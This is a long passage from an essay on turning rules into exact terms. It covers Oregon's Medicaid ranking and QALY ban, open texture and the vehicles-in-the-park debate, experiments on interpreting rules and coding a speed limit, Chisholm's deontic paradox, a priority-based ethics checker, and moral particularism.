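The survey may also have asked the wrong question. In an earlier study, Peter Ubel and his colleagues asked people to rate life with a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health), the average rating was 92. Taken literally, that rating means that curing 12 or 13 people of their cysts does as much good as preventing one death. Hardly anyone would spend a health budget that way, which suggests that people misuse the scale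 by exaggerating small departures from normal health. Jonathan Baron and others found that people rated conditions as less bad, and more consistently, when they first had to decide whether a condition was closer to death or to normal health.

Researchers can instead ask people directly about rationing. In the person trade-off method, people say how many saved lives would be worth as much as curing 100 people of some condition. Baron and Ubel describe someone who rates a condition at 0.5, halfway between death and health, but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. Her choice values each cure at less than a quarter of a life, though her rating implies half. If Oregon had taken its weights from choices like hers, treatments for mild conditions would have moved down the list, and the formula would have included at least some of the priority that Hadorn thought it left out. The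 dispute between the two diagnoses is partly about whether to call this a correction to the data or a change in what the formula measures.

Baron and Ubel tested a further explanation, that people consider cost when they rate treatments but neglect it when they look at a finished list. In their first experiment, 70 people recruited online rated how much good 16 treatments did, from antibiotics for pneumonia at $30 to a liver transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis at $100,000. They rated each treatment four times, in random order across all the treatments: once with no cost given, and once each at half, equal to and double a standard cost. The researchers ranked the treatments for each person by that person's own ratings at the standard cost, then showed them the list with the costs and asked which items were too high or too low.

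Of the 70 participants, 47 wanted changes to their lists. They tended to move up expensive treatments (the average correlation between an item's cost and its upward movement was 0.11) and those they had rated as most beneficial when they saw no cost (0.10). Both tendencies were weak. But the participants were objecting to rankings built from their own answers, with the prices in front of them, whereas Oregon's commissioners were looking at a ranking built from other people's answers. The participants had also given cost little weight in their original ratings. A tenfold rise in cost lowered those ratings by about 2.5 points out of 100, while in Oregon's formula it makes the score ten times worse.

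Baron and Ubel attribute the changes to the prominence effect, people's tendency to choose by whichever attribute seems most important. In an earlier study, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. When others had to say how many lives the first programme must save to be as good as the second, they usually gave a number above 100. One of these answers must be mistaken, but we can't tell which from the experiment. A commissioner who moves appendectomy up the list may be neglecting its cost, or she may have considered the cost and decided that saving a life is worth more than repairing 50 teeth.

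Oregon's bad data were enough to spoil the 1990 list. The experiments give some reason to think that people would have wanted to rearrange even an accurate list, though probably less.

### Categories in place of costs

For its next list, in 1991, the commission first sorted treatments into 17 categories. The commissioners scored each category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to someone at risk of needing it, and whether a basic package of care had to include it. They compared, discussed and revised their scores, then reordered some categories by collective judgement. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, such as appendectomy, came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that bring little or no improvement in quality of life came last.

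The commission then sorted 709 condition-treatment pairs into categories and ranked the pairs within each category by net benefit, leaving out cost and duration. Finally, the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved items up or down, considering cost again along with professional judgement and what they took to be community values. They had based their view of those values partly on 47 public meetings with about 1,000 participants. According to Bodenheimer, two thirds of the people at the commission's forums were health care providers and only 5% were on Medicaid.

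The legislature funded treatments through line 587. The line-by-line review also caught some bad placements that the categories had produced. For example, the commission had put treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure that accompanies severe liver disease, in the third category, at line 166. But many clinicians regarded the condition as untreatable, so the commissioners moved it down to line 606, which left it unfunded.

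### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to depart from Medicaid's usual rules. In August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services refused, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department argued that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", since people without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life of those who have it. The commission had noted in its report that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than did people who had not.

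In the survey, needing a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control took 0.373 off quality of life, so a year in that state counted as 0.627 of a healthy year. A treatment that saved patients' lives but left them using wheelchairs would therefore be credited with less benefit than one that saved as many lives and restored full health. Oregon scored the typical patient for each condition, so a wheelchair user's appendicitis treatment would not have ranked lower because of her wheelchair. But people whose treatment could save their lives without curing them had reason to object.

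The department and the OTA disagreed about how much the survey mattered. The OTA found that net benefit was not an important determinant of the final order. The department cited Oregon's own analysis, in which replacing the survey values with a constant of 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161. Both can be right, since 120 services are only about a sixth of the list. But a move of 30 places matters a lot to patients whose treatment is near the funding line.

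In its refusal, the department also objected to the commissioners' adjustments by hand, which had improved on the formula's ranking but were open to some of the same objections. The commissioners had moved treatments partly according to "quality of life" and "ability to function", and the department said that both values favoured people without disabilities. It also objected that liver transplants would be available for most cirrhosis (line 366) but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol (line 690), with no apparent medical reason.

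Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal somewhat questionable, and reports that some people in Oregon suspected President George Bush of wanting to avoid the label of "rationing president" in an election year. The commission wrote another list anyway, based on each treatment's effect on the probability of death or disability. About 85% of the items kept almost the same rank. The two methods may have measured much the same thing, or the commissioners may have known roughly what order they wanted and adjusted each method until they got it. Tengs and colleagues say the 1993 list relied mainly on improvement in five-year survival and on human judgement.

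The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994. By 1997 it had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and complaints about the list were rare. Bodenheimer gives several reasons. Most treatments below the line did little good, and the plan covered transplants and dental care, which Oregon's Medicaid patients had previously lacked. Doctors could also sometimes choose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness fell below it. Most importantly, 87% of patients belonged to managed-care plans, which received a fixed payment per member and could ignore the line at their own expense. One of these plans paid $75,000 for chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was below the line and of unproven value. The good results came from both the list and the freedom of doctors and managed-care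 plans to depart from it.

### The formula of 2008

In 2008 the commission adopted a new formula, which the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out. It has nine categories, with weights that run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that has little or no effect on health. Each line of the list receives a score:

score = category weight × (healthy life + suffering + population effects + vulnerability + prevention) × effectiveness × need

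"Healthy life" is the benefit to the patient, from 0 to 10. The other terms in the brackets run from 0 to 5 and cover the suffering that the condition causes, its effects on other people, whether it affects vulnerable groups and, in two categories only, whether early treatment prevents complications. Effectiveness also runs from 0 to 5. Need is the share of the time that a patient requires medical services, from 0 to 1. Cost only breaks ties. The state gives two examples:

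| | Schizophrenic disorders | Minor sprains |
|---|---|---|
| Category weight | 75 | 5 |
| Healthy life | 8 | 1 |
| Suffering | 4 | 1 |
| Population effects | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerability | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 2 |
| Need | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total score | 3,600 | 2 |

The formula gives schizophrenia a score of 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600 and sprains a score of 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

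The commission had also changed its priorities. In 1991 it used appendectomy as the model example of the highest category. In 2008 it listed appendectomy as an example in the sixth category, treatment for fatal conditions, which had a weight of 40. Preventive services, which included routine dental examinations, had a weight of 95, so a life-saving operation needed almost 2.4 times as many points from the rest of the formula to get the same score. It might well get them, because it does the patient so much good. But the commission chose these weights deliberately, to keep people healthy instead of waiting until they were ill, and a commission guided only by the rule of rescue would be very unlikely to choose them.

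The Oregon Health Authority reports that the commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this method, compared with more than 70% under the previous one. The new formula clearly reproduces their judgements much better, partly because it contains more of them. The commission picked the category weights to give an appropriate result in most cases, and many of the scores are matters of opinion. For instance, schizophrenia gets 0 for vulnerability, although the definition mentions people with certain debilitating illnesses. A 5 would have raised its total to 4,725. The 5% figure is evidence of high apparent coverage, like that of a consent rule that fits the complaints it came from. It also counts all lines equally, so it does not measure how much was at stake in the lines the commissioners still had to move.

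### The end of the ranking

In 2024, Paul Terdal, a health consumer advocate, revived the 1992 objection by sending legislators the old federal refusal in support of a ban on QALYs. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) forbids the commission to rely on any "quality of life in general measure" when it judges a service's value or cost-effectiveness. The bill defines such a measure as an assessment that values a year in perfect health above a year in less than perfect health. The governor signed the bill on March 20, 2024 (Plural Policy, 2024), and it took effect on January 1, 2025.

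The ban has exceptions. The commission may use research that mentions such a measure if a trained staff member finds that the measure did not influence the conclusions, and if someone removes every reference to it before the commissioners see the research. The commission may also still use patients' ratings of their own pain or physical function from clinical trials. In the presentation *Changes to HERC statute*, the commission's director, Gingerich (2024), stresses this difference between quality of life and QALYs.

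The ban meets the disability objection, but it leaves open how to compare pain relief with extra years of life, which QALYs were designed to do. If every year of life counts the same, a hip replacement that ends years of pain without prolonging life adds nothing to the total. The commission can still read trials that measure the pain, but the law also requires it to consider cost-effectiveness and provides no method for comparing the two benefits.

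As of December 2026, the list is still in force, and Medicaid funds the first 470 of its 641 lines. The Oregon Health Authority's *Biennial & Other Reports to Governor and Legislature* confirms that the commission still uses the 2008 method. But the federal government has ordered the state, by January 1, 2027, to stop using rank to decide coverage. A bill to align state law with this order failed in 2026, though Oregon Health Authority (2026) had told legislators that it would make the change even without the bill.

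From January, Oregon's Medicaid program is due to cover all medically necessary treatment in each category of service that the state includes. The commission finished reviewing the unfunded lines in 2025 to decide which treatments met that standard, and the state expects the extra coverage to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7% (Wilson, 2026, *Notice of Intent*). The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* lists tension headaches and fibromyalgia among the conditions that will gain coverage. The list will remain as guidance on what counts as medically necessary, a term Eddy once called "hopelessly vague" (quoted in Bodenheimer).

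## What is lost when a plain rule is put into exact terms?

Oregon is giving up a numerical cut-off and going back to the words "medically necessary", which officials will have to interpret. Most people who write specifications do the opposite, starting with an ordinary phrase that seems clear and trying to state it so exactly that nobody has to interpret it. This requires them to answer questions the phrase left open, often without noticing.

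### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, while arguing against the view that observation can conclusively verify a statement about the world. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and we look at the animal, touch it and hear it purr. Waismann asked what we would say if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. It might be a very odd cat or a new species, and the ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't tell us which, because nobody ever needed to decide. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's explanation that "we cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which people will use such words.

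Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and defining it as over 185 cm removes the doubt. "Cat" rarely causes doubt in daily life, but it has open texture, which means that a sharper definition settles only the doubts its author has thought of. If a zoologist defines cats by their DNA, we can still imagine an animal with a cat's DNA that looks and behaves like a dog.

The legal philosopher Hart (1958) made a similar point about law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He later borrowed Waismann's phrase for it, though scholars dispute whether he meant quite the same thing. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a rule has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In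 the core, an official can apply the rule without asking whether it is a good one.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied with a case that seems to belong to the core. Local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller read Hart as saying that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core. Fuller himself thought that nobody can apply a rule, even to a family car, without some idea of the rule's purpose.

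The truck example doesn't prove quite that much. A park keeper can turn away a car without thinking about purposes, and Hart could say that the rule does forbid the truck and that the council should make an exception. But the example is still a problem for anyone who hopes to formalise the rule. Open texture causes trouble at the edges of a word's meaning, and the truck is near the centre of what "vehicle" means, so a complete list of vehicles would not have helped.

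Defining "vehicle" more exactly creates new problems. A teaching exercise from the UMKC School of Law lists people who arrive at the park gate. If we define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor that carries a person, the rule keeps out a teenager on a moped, as we would hope. It also keeps out an elderly woman sharing her motorised wheelchair with her grandson, and a worker who has come to cut the grass on a riding mower. But it lets in a young man on a mountain bike, who is more likely than either of them to knock somebody over. We could instead ban whatever endangers other visitors, but then the keeper would have to judge what is dangerous.

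In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida tested whether people go by a rule's wording or its purpose. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around and barked. The owner's stated aim was to stop dogs from bothering customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases.

| What the customer brought | Said it broke the rule |
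|---|---|
| Dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% |
| Badly behaved dog | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looked like a toy | 90% |
| Guide dog | 48% |
| Stuffed dog (taxidermy) | 44% |
| Robot dog | 27% |
| Cat | 23% |
| Goldfish | 7% |

Both wording and purpose affected the answers, and across the paper's four studies wording had the stronger effect. On a seven-point scale, people rated the guide dog about as likely to bother customers as the quiet dog (2.5 against 2.6) and slightly more clearly a dog (6.5 against 6.1), yet far fewer thought the guide dog broke the rule. Neither the wording nor the owner's purpose explains that difference. People presumably thought that a blind customer should be able to eat out, which the owner had not mentioned. A programmer who encoded both the ban and its stated purpose would still have missed this exception.

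There are good reasons to follow the wording anyway. Struchiner and colleagues cite Schauer's argument that doing so is quicker and cheaper, and that judges who seek the best result in each case may make more mistakes overall than judges who follow a slightly faulty rule. A town might sensibly accept the loss of one memorial so that every driver can predict how the rule will apply.

### Thirty-seven thousand readers of one rule

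If people follow a rule because it is predictable, it needs to mean much the same thing to everyone. David Turner turned Hart's example into an online game, *No Vehicles in the Park*. Players read the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide whether it is broken in a series of cases, including emergency vehicles, an orbiting space station and a Second World War tank that no longer works and is part of a memorial. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, the programmer Dan Luu analysed the answers of 36,902 people.

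These players gave 9,432 different sets of answers. The most popular set came from 11.7% of them. The next two, with 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only over the tank. One player wrote on the forum Hacker News that the answers were "crystal-clear", and many readers agreed. According to Luu, this player's answers matched the most popular set, so the other 88.3% of players disagreed with them on at least one case.

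Luu also puts the average agreement between players at about 0.01%, which is misleading. He divides the number of players by the number of sets to get 3.9 people per set, which is 0.01% of all players. This counts a set that only one person chose as much as a set that more than 4,000 people chose. The chance that two randomly picked players both gave the same one of the three most popular sets is 0.117² + 0.085² + 0.065², or about 2.5%. All the other sets together add less than one percentage point. So the average player agreed completely with roughly 3% of the others, and the median player with only 0.16%.

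Complete agreement is also a demanding test. If each player had an independent 90% chance of giving the majority answer to each of 20 questions, only about 12% would side with the majority every time. Luu's figures are therefore compatible with wide agreement about most single cases. That may be enough for a keeper who deals with one visitor at a time, but a programmer has to settle all the cases in advance.

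Some of the disagreement may have been about what counts as breaking the rule, rather than about vehicles. The player who found everything clear thought that ambulances on duty "don't have to follow the sign". Another player might also let the ambulance in but think it breaks the rule for a good reason. These two would give opposite answers in the game even though they agree that the ambulance should be let in.

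The players had chosen to take part, and most of them came from Hacker News. Luu thinks, plausibly, that this made agreement easier because the site's readers are more alike than the general public. But people who enjoy a game about definitions may also be unusually willing to argue that a space station is in the park. Turner's cases weren't sampled from real parks either, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a keeper would face a dispute. The results do show that people who find a rule obvious can't rely on others to read it the same way.

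### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks much safer to formalise than a ban on vehicles, because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They collected a Toyota Prius's speed from its on-board computer over an hour-long commute and added a table of speed limits for the route. They gave the data to 52 programmers, working separately, and asked each to write a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

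The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent, which meant tolerating minor infractions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and that the researchers also explained it to the students in person.

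According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets on this one trip. On most days the route had no more than two police cars, and often none.

Much depended on how the programmers counted offences. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and a sensor records these speeds, one second apart: 29, 31, 32, 30, 31, 36, 33, 29, 31, 30.

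| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 30 | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 30 | 3 |
| Each trip that goes above 30 at any point | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 35 (5 mph tolerance) | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 40 (10 mph tolerance) | 0 |

A sensor that took readings twice as often would roughly double the first figure, even if the car were driven the same way. Legislators had little reason to say whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, because an officer with a speed gun usually measures a passing car once. Officers also allow a tolerance, commonly 5 to 10 mph. Without it, even careful drivers would get tickets, since the Prius went over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

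According to Robohub, the students said no when the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself.

The experiment probably exaggerates how unclear speed limits are. Some of the spread must come from the instructions, since the researchers told one group to be strict and another to be lenient. The students had no legal training, and all the data came from one drive. A traffic authority could also choose a row of the table, publish it and apply it to everyone. The researchers recommended something like this, with a body to set standards for automated enforcement and code that the public can inspect. The danger is that a programmer trying to finish the job will choose the row alone, instead of someone with the authority to make law.

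In their later article, Hartzog and colleagues argue for keeping some human discretion even where a machine could do the work, because legislators wrote many laws expecting patchy and expensive enforcement. They acknowledge that discretion also lets officials treat people unequally. But automated systems need not enforce a rule exactly as written. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a paper on automated ball and strike calls, finds a deliberate gap between the rule and what the technology enforces.

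Exact rules can also leave open the order in which officials should apply them. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, tests an example that an earlier researcher, Crafa, had found in Italy's electoral law. The law first fixes how many seats each party or coalition wins nationally and then spreads them over 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractional remainders, except those that have already reached their national total. Suppose a party is one seat short of its total and has the largest remainder in both Turin and Naples. Its Turin candidate goes to parliament if officials start with Turin, but its Naples candidate goes instead if they start with Naples.

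Coppola applied the law to the votes from the 2022 Chamber of Deputies election. If officials take the constituencies one after another, reversing the order replaces six deputies with six others. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes. Italian officials actually read the law so that the order makes no difference, except in ties. Coppola's version of that reading matched 389 of the 391 seats in the model by name. If officials had instead taken the constituencies one after another, in the order of their own worksheets, four deputies would have lost their seats to four other people, although every party would have kept the same number of seats.

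Coppola claims only that each reading is a possible way to carry out the text, not that a court would accept every one. But lawyers could easily read the law for years without noticing the problem, because each clause is clear on its own.

### An "ought" that logic can't translate

A drafter might hope to avoid all this by writing rules in a formal logic, with a fixed meaning for every symbol and a stated rule for every step. Logicians have developed deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may", partly for this purpose. But its standard version has trouble with four ordinary sentences that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In slightly modernised form, they are:

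1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could easily be true together, and none of them follows from the other three. A good translation should preserve both facts.

Let *g* mean that Jones goes and *t* that he tells his neighbours he is coming. *Op* means that *p* ought to be the case, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary logic:

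- **K:** if *O(p → q)* and *Op*, then *Oq*.
- **D:** *Op* and *O¬p* are never both true.
- **N:** if *p* is a logical truth, then *Op*.

The most literal translation of Chisholm's sentences is:

1. *Og*
2. *O(g → t)*
3. *¬g → O¬t*
4. *¬g*

The first two lines give *Ot* by K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The last two give *O¬t*, so he ought not to tell them. D rules out having both, so the translation contradicts itself, although the English sentences are consistent.

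Writing the third sentence in the same form as the second, as *O(¬g → ¬t)*, removes the contradiction, because the fact that Jones stays at home no longer produces a duty. But it also makes the third sentence redundant, because it now follows from the first. In this logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so *g → (¬g → ¬t)* is a logical truth. N lets us put *O* in front of it, and K then combines it with *Og* to give *O(¬g → ¬t)*. The same steps also prove *O(¬g → t)*, which appears to mean that Jones should announce a visit he isn't going to make.

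We could instead write the second sentence like the third, as *g → Ot*, but then it is redundant too, because it follows from *¬g*. Making both changes makes both sentences redundant.

The trouble arises because *Op* is true in this logic if *p* holds in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they ought to. Jones goes in all of those worlds, so the logic can't rank the worlds where he stays at home. But any practical specification has to cover what people should do after someone breaks a rule. For example, a park council may well want to ban vehicles and also require any driver who enters anyway to keep below 5 mph.

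Chisholm's paradox is a defect in one formal language and doesn't show that morality contradicts itself. Logicians have repaired the defect, for example by giving conditional duties their own symbol, *O(q | p)*, which means that *q* is true in the best worlds where *p* is true. With that symbol, the four sentences are consistent and independent again. But we can still derive that ideally Jones tells his neighbours he is coming, so the logic needs a further rule for what he should do now that he isn't going.

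### Rules that give way

The most promising reply uses defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. Unlike ordinary logic, a defeasible logic can withdraw a conclusion when new information is added. Chisholm's second sentence gives Jones a reason to tell his neighbours, and the third gives him a reason not to. If the third takes priority once he has stayed at home, he should not tell them. The logic must also keep his original duty in force, because staying at home broke that duty without cancelling it.

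Lawyers already write much like this, with a general rule followed by exceptions, and *Catala* (2021) builds a programming language for statutes around that pattern. Its user study asked French lawyers whether they could certify that some code exactly matched a US tax provision. Many could not, even after 15 minutes of questions and answers. The paper attributes this to their unfamiliarity with American tax law. If that is right, checking a translation takes someone who knows both the code and the law.

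*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) applies priorities to ethics. Its program lists properties with priorities, such as protecting life (100), avoiding serious harm (90), truthfulness (50) and privacy (40). For every available action, the program counts the violations at each priority level. It then compares two actions from the highest level down and prefers the one with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. A property can also be "hard", like the ban on discrimination. The program rejects any action that violates a hard property if another available action does not violate it.

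Suppose an attacker asks an AI system where somebody is. A true answer would violate the protection of life and a lie would violate truthfulness, which ranks lower, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the violation of truthfulness. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that it can't decide, so that a person can step in.

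Drechsler and Plump do not discuss Jones, but their method can rank his options. Suppose the higher property is that he helps his neighbours and the lower one is that they know whether to expect him.

| Option | Fails to help | Leaves them with the wrong idea | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes without telling them | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stays at home and doesn't say he is coming | 1 | 0 | 3 |
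| Stays at home but says he is coming | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If Jones refuses to go, only the last two options remain, and the program picks the right one. It avoids the paradox because it compares whole actions without deriving one duty from another.

The demonstration covered only five scenarios: the attacker, a conflict between privacy and preventing harm, a tie, a discriminatory choice and an assistant that manipulates a user. Drechsler and Plump supplied the facts of each as true-or-false labels. They propose using such checks throughout the training of AI models, but they did not attempt this in the demonstration. The results show that the method can produce sensible exceptions from a short list, but they do not show how often its verdicts would be acceptable in cases that Drechsler and Plump did not pick.

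The list also contains hidden exceptions. Its privacy property is avoiding "unjustified disclosure", and its commitments bind "unless dominated by a higher principle". Someone who calls a disclosure unjustified has already decided that the emergency didn't excuse it, a decision that was supposed to follow from the priorities.

The program warns about undecided cases only when two plans tie. Suppose one plan means drowning a litter of kittens but violates nothing on the list, while another reveals a stranger's address. The program picks the first plan without warning, because the two differ on privacy and nobody listed cruelty to animals. But it would ask for help choosing between two harmless greetings, since neither violates anything. A strict order can also let a small danger to life outweigh any number of broken promises, as with the three doctors' ranking of duties. Drechsler and Plump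 accept that such an order may be too rigid, and suggest thresholds and priorities that vary with context.

They also state that their guarantees depend on the labels. If someone labels a manipulative message as honest advice, the program can follow its rules perfectly and still choose that message. The label "manipulative" can be as hard to apply as "vehicle". A doctor who tells a smoker how her father died of lung cancer is appealing to the smoker's emotions, and two careful people might well disagree about whether she is manipulating him.

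## Can ethics be put into principles at all?

Two people who disagree about whether the doctor is manipulating her patient may run out of arguments, leaving one to ask, "But don't you see?" McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that moral judgement depends on this kind of seeing. He thinks ethics is not codifiable, meaning that no set of principles, applied mechanically, would give the right verdict every time. If he is right, Oregon could have kept improving its formulas forever without finishing them.

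### A code that its own author would overrule

Many people picture a moral judgement as a deduction from two premises. A general premise states what someone ought to do in a certain kind of situation, and a particular premise states that this is such a situation. For example, people ought to comfort friends who are in trouble, and Anna is Tom's friend and is in trouble, so Tom ought to comfort her. All the moral content is in the general premise, while the particular premise only states a fact. If every moral judgement worked like this, formalising ethics would mean collecting the general premises.

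McDowell discusses someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. A deduction from a premise about helping friends seems to explain what he does. But if he had also promised to drive the host's elderly mother home, that premise wouldn't determine which concern he should act on. A ranking of concerns would, but McDowell denies that anyone can write one in advance that covers every situation. A good person relies instead on an ability to notice which fact matters most in each case.

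McDowell claims that however subtly and thoughtfully someone writes the code, cases will "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically strikes him as wrong. He need not have changed his mind, because no formula could have captured his view in the first place.

McDowell offers little direct evidence for the word "inevitably". He cites Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part, and says that an unprejudiced reader should find it quite implausible that any adult's moral outlook can be codified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that brilliant philosophers have searched for principles that codify morality, but no set of principles has won wide agreement. This lack of agreement is weak evidence, since philosophers also disagree about questions that surely have answers.

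McDowell argues mainly against the assumption that judging consistently, which means treating like cases alike, requires following a rule about which cases are alike, even if the judge can't state it. On this assumption, a judge without such a rule is deciding by whim. He thinks this prejudice stops people from agreeing with him.

### "Add 2"

McDowell replies with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil has to extend a series by adding 2 each time. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008. He thinks he is going on in the same way, and nobody can persuade him that he has made a mistake.

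Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". While he was getting the numbers right, we would have said that he had grasped the first rule, and we might have pictured this grasp as a mechanism in his mind that produced his answers. Asking him wouldn't have helped, because he would have said that he was adding 2 each time.

McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that an ordinary pupil will write 1002. But he thinks the imagined mechanism adds nothing to our grounds for confidence, because our only evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he argues that we rely instead on shared interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. If arithmetic rests on a shared sense of similarity, we can't call a moral judgement inconsistent just because it rests on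 one too.

He makes a related point about teaching. Adults show a child what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why, and the child can then deal with new cases. This is remarkable, but it would be at least as remarkable if the child had worked out, from so few examples, a universal formula that no adult can state.

The argument removes an objection to uncodifiable ethics without showing that ethics is uncodifiable. The rule "add 2" is itself codifiable, since people agree that 1002 follows 1000 and a pocket calculator gets it right. A criterion of fairness that worked as well would satisfy a drafter, whatever philosophers said about its foundations. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). If Kant's basic moral principle turned out to have the same status as an elementary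 rule of logic, they write, "Kantians could sleep easily". McDowell grants in a note that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind ethics has, and calls this a significant fact about mathematics.

Some philosophers object that McDowell reaches his conclusion only because his idea of virtue is unusually demanding. He holds that a virtue produces nothing but right conduct. A kind person must therefore notice when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, which takes fairness as well as kindness. By the same reasoning, each virtue requires all the others, so codifying kindness in this sense would mean codifying all of ethics. On a more modest view, kindness is a readiness to treat other people's feelings as a reason, and we could write down "the fact that an act would hurt someone counts against it" without knowing when that reason should outweigh others.

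### Reasons that change sides

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory out of duties that always count for or against an act, but settle the matter only if no other duty conflicts with them. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) lists the main ones: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, repay what others have done for us, be just, do good, improve ourselves and avoid harming others. If Ruth has promised to meet a colleague and passes an injured cyclist on the way, she has a duty to each of them, and the one she sets aside still counts. Ross gives her no formula for ranking the two, so she has to judge which matters more.

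A list like Ross's isn't meant to produce overall verdicts, so it avoids McDowell's objection, but it also isn't a formal criterion. Someone could add weights to the duties, as Oregon did with its categories, but McDowell would then expect cases in which the weights give the wrong answer.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading critic of moral principles, thinks that even a list of duties is too strong a claim. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and is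 no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red.

Dancy thinks moral reasons behave the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating from torturing somebody. If Dancy is right, a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each feature of an act will go wrong however carefully the drafter chooses the numbers, because the same feature should add points in one case and subtract them in another.

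Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. Illegality, for instance, may matter only because breaking the law tends to harm people or take unfair advantage of them. If so, we shouldn't expect it to count the same way every time. Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. It is harder to think of a case in which an animal's pain counts in favour of hurting it than one in which breaking the law is admirable.

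McKeever and Ridge reply that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another and still follow principles. In their example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but not if it is also offensive or the audience won't appreciate it, and it is a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre. A drafter could write these conditions into a rule. Oregon's 2008 formula already does a simple version of this. It multiplies the points for suffering by the treatment's effectiveness, so a patient's suffering adds a great deal to a treatment's score if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't.

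Dancy answers that if reasons work as he thinks, any principle that happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge say this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same as being pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

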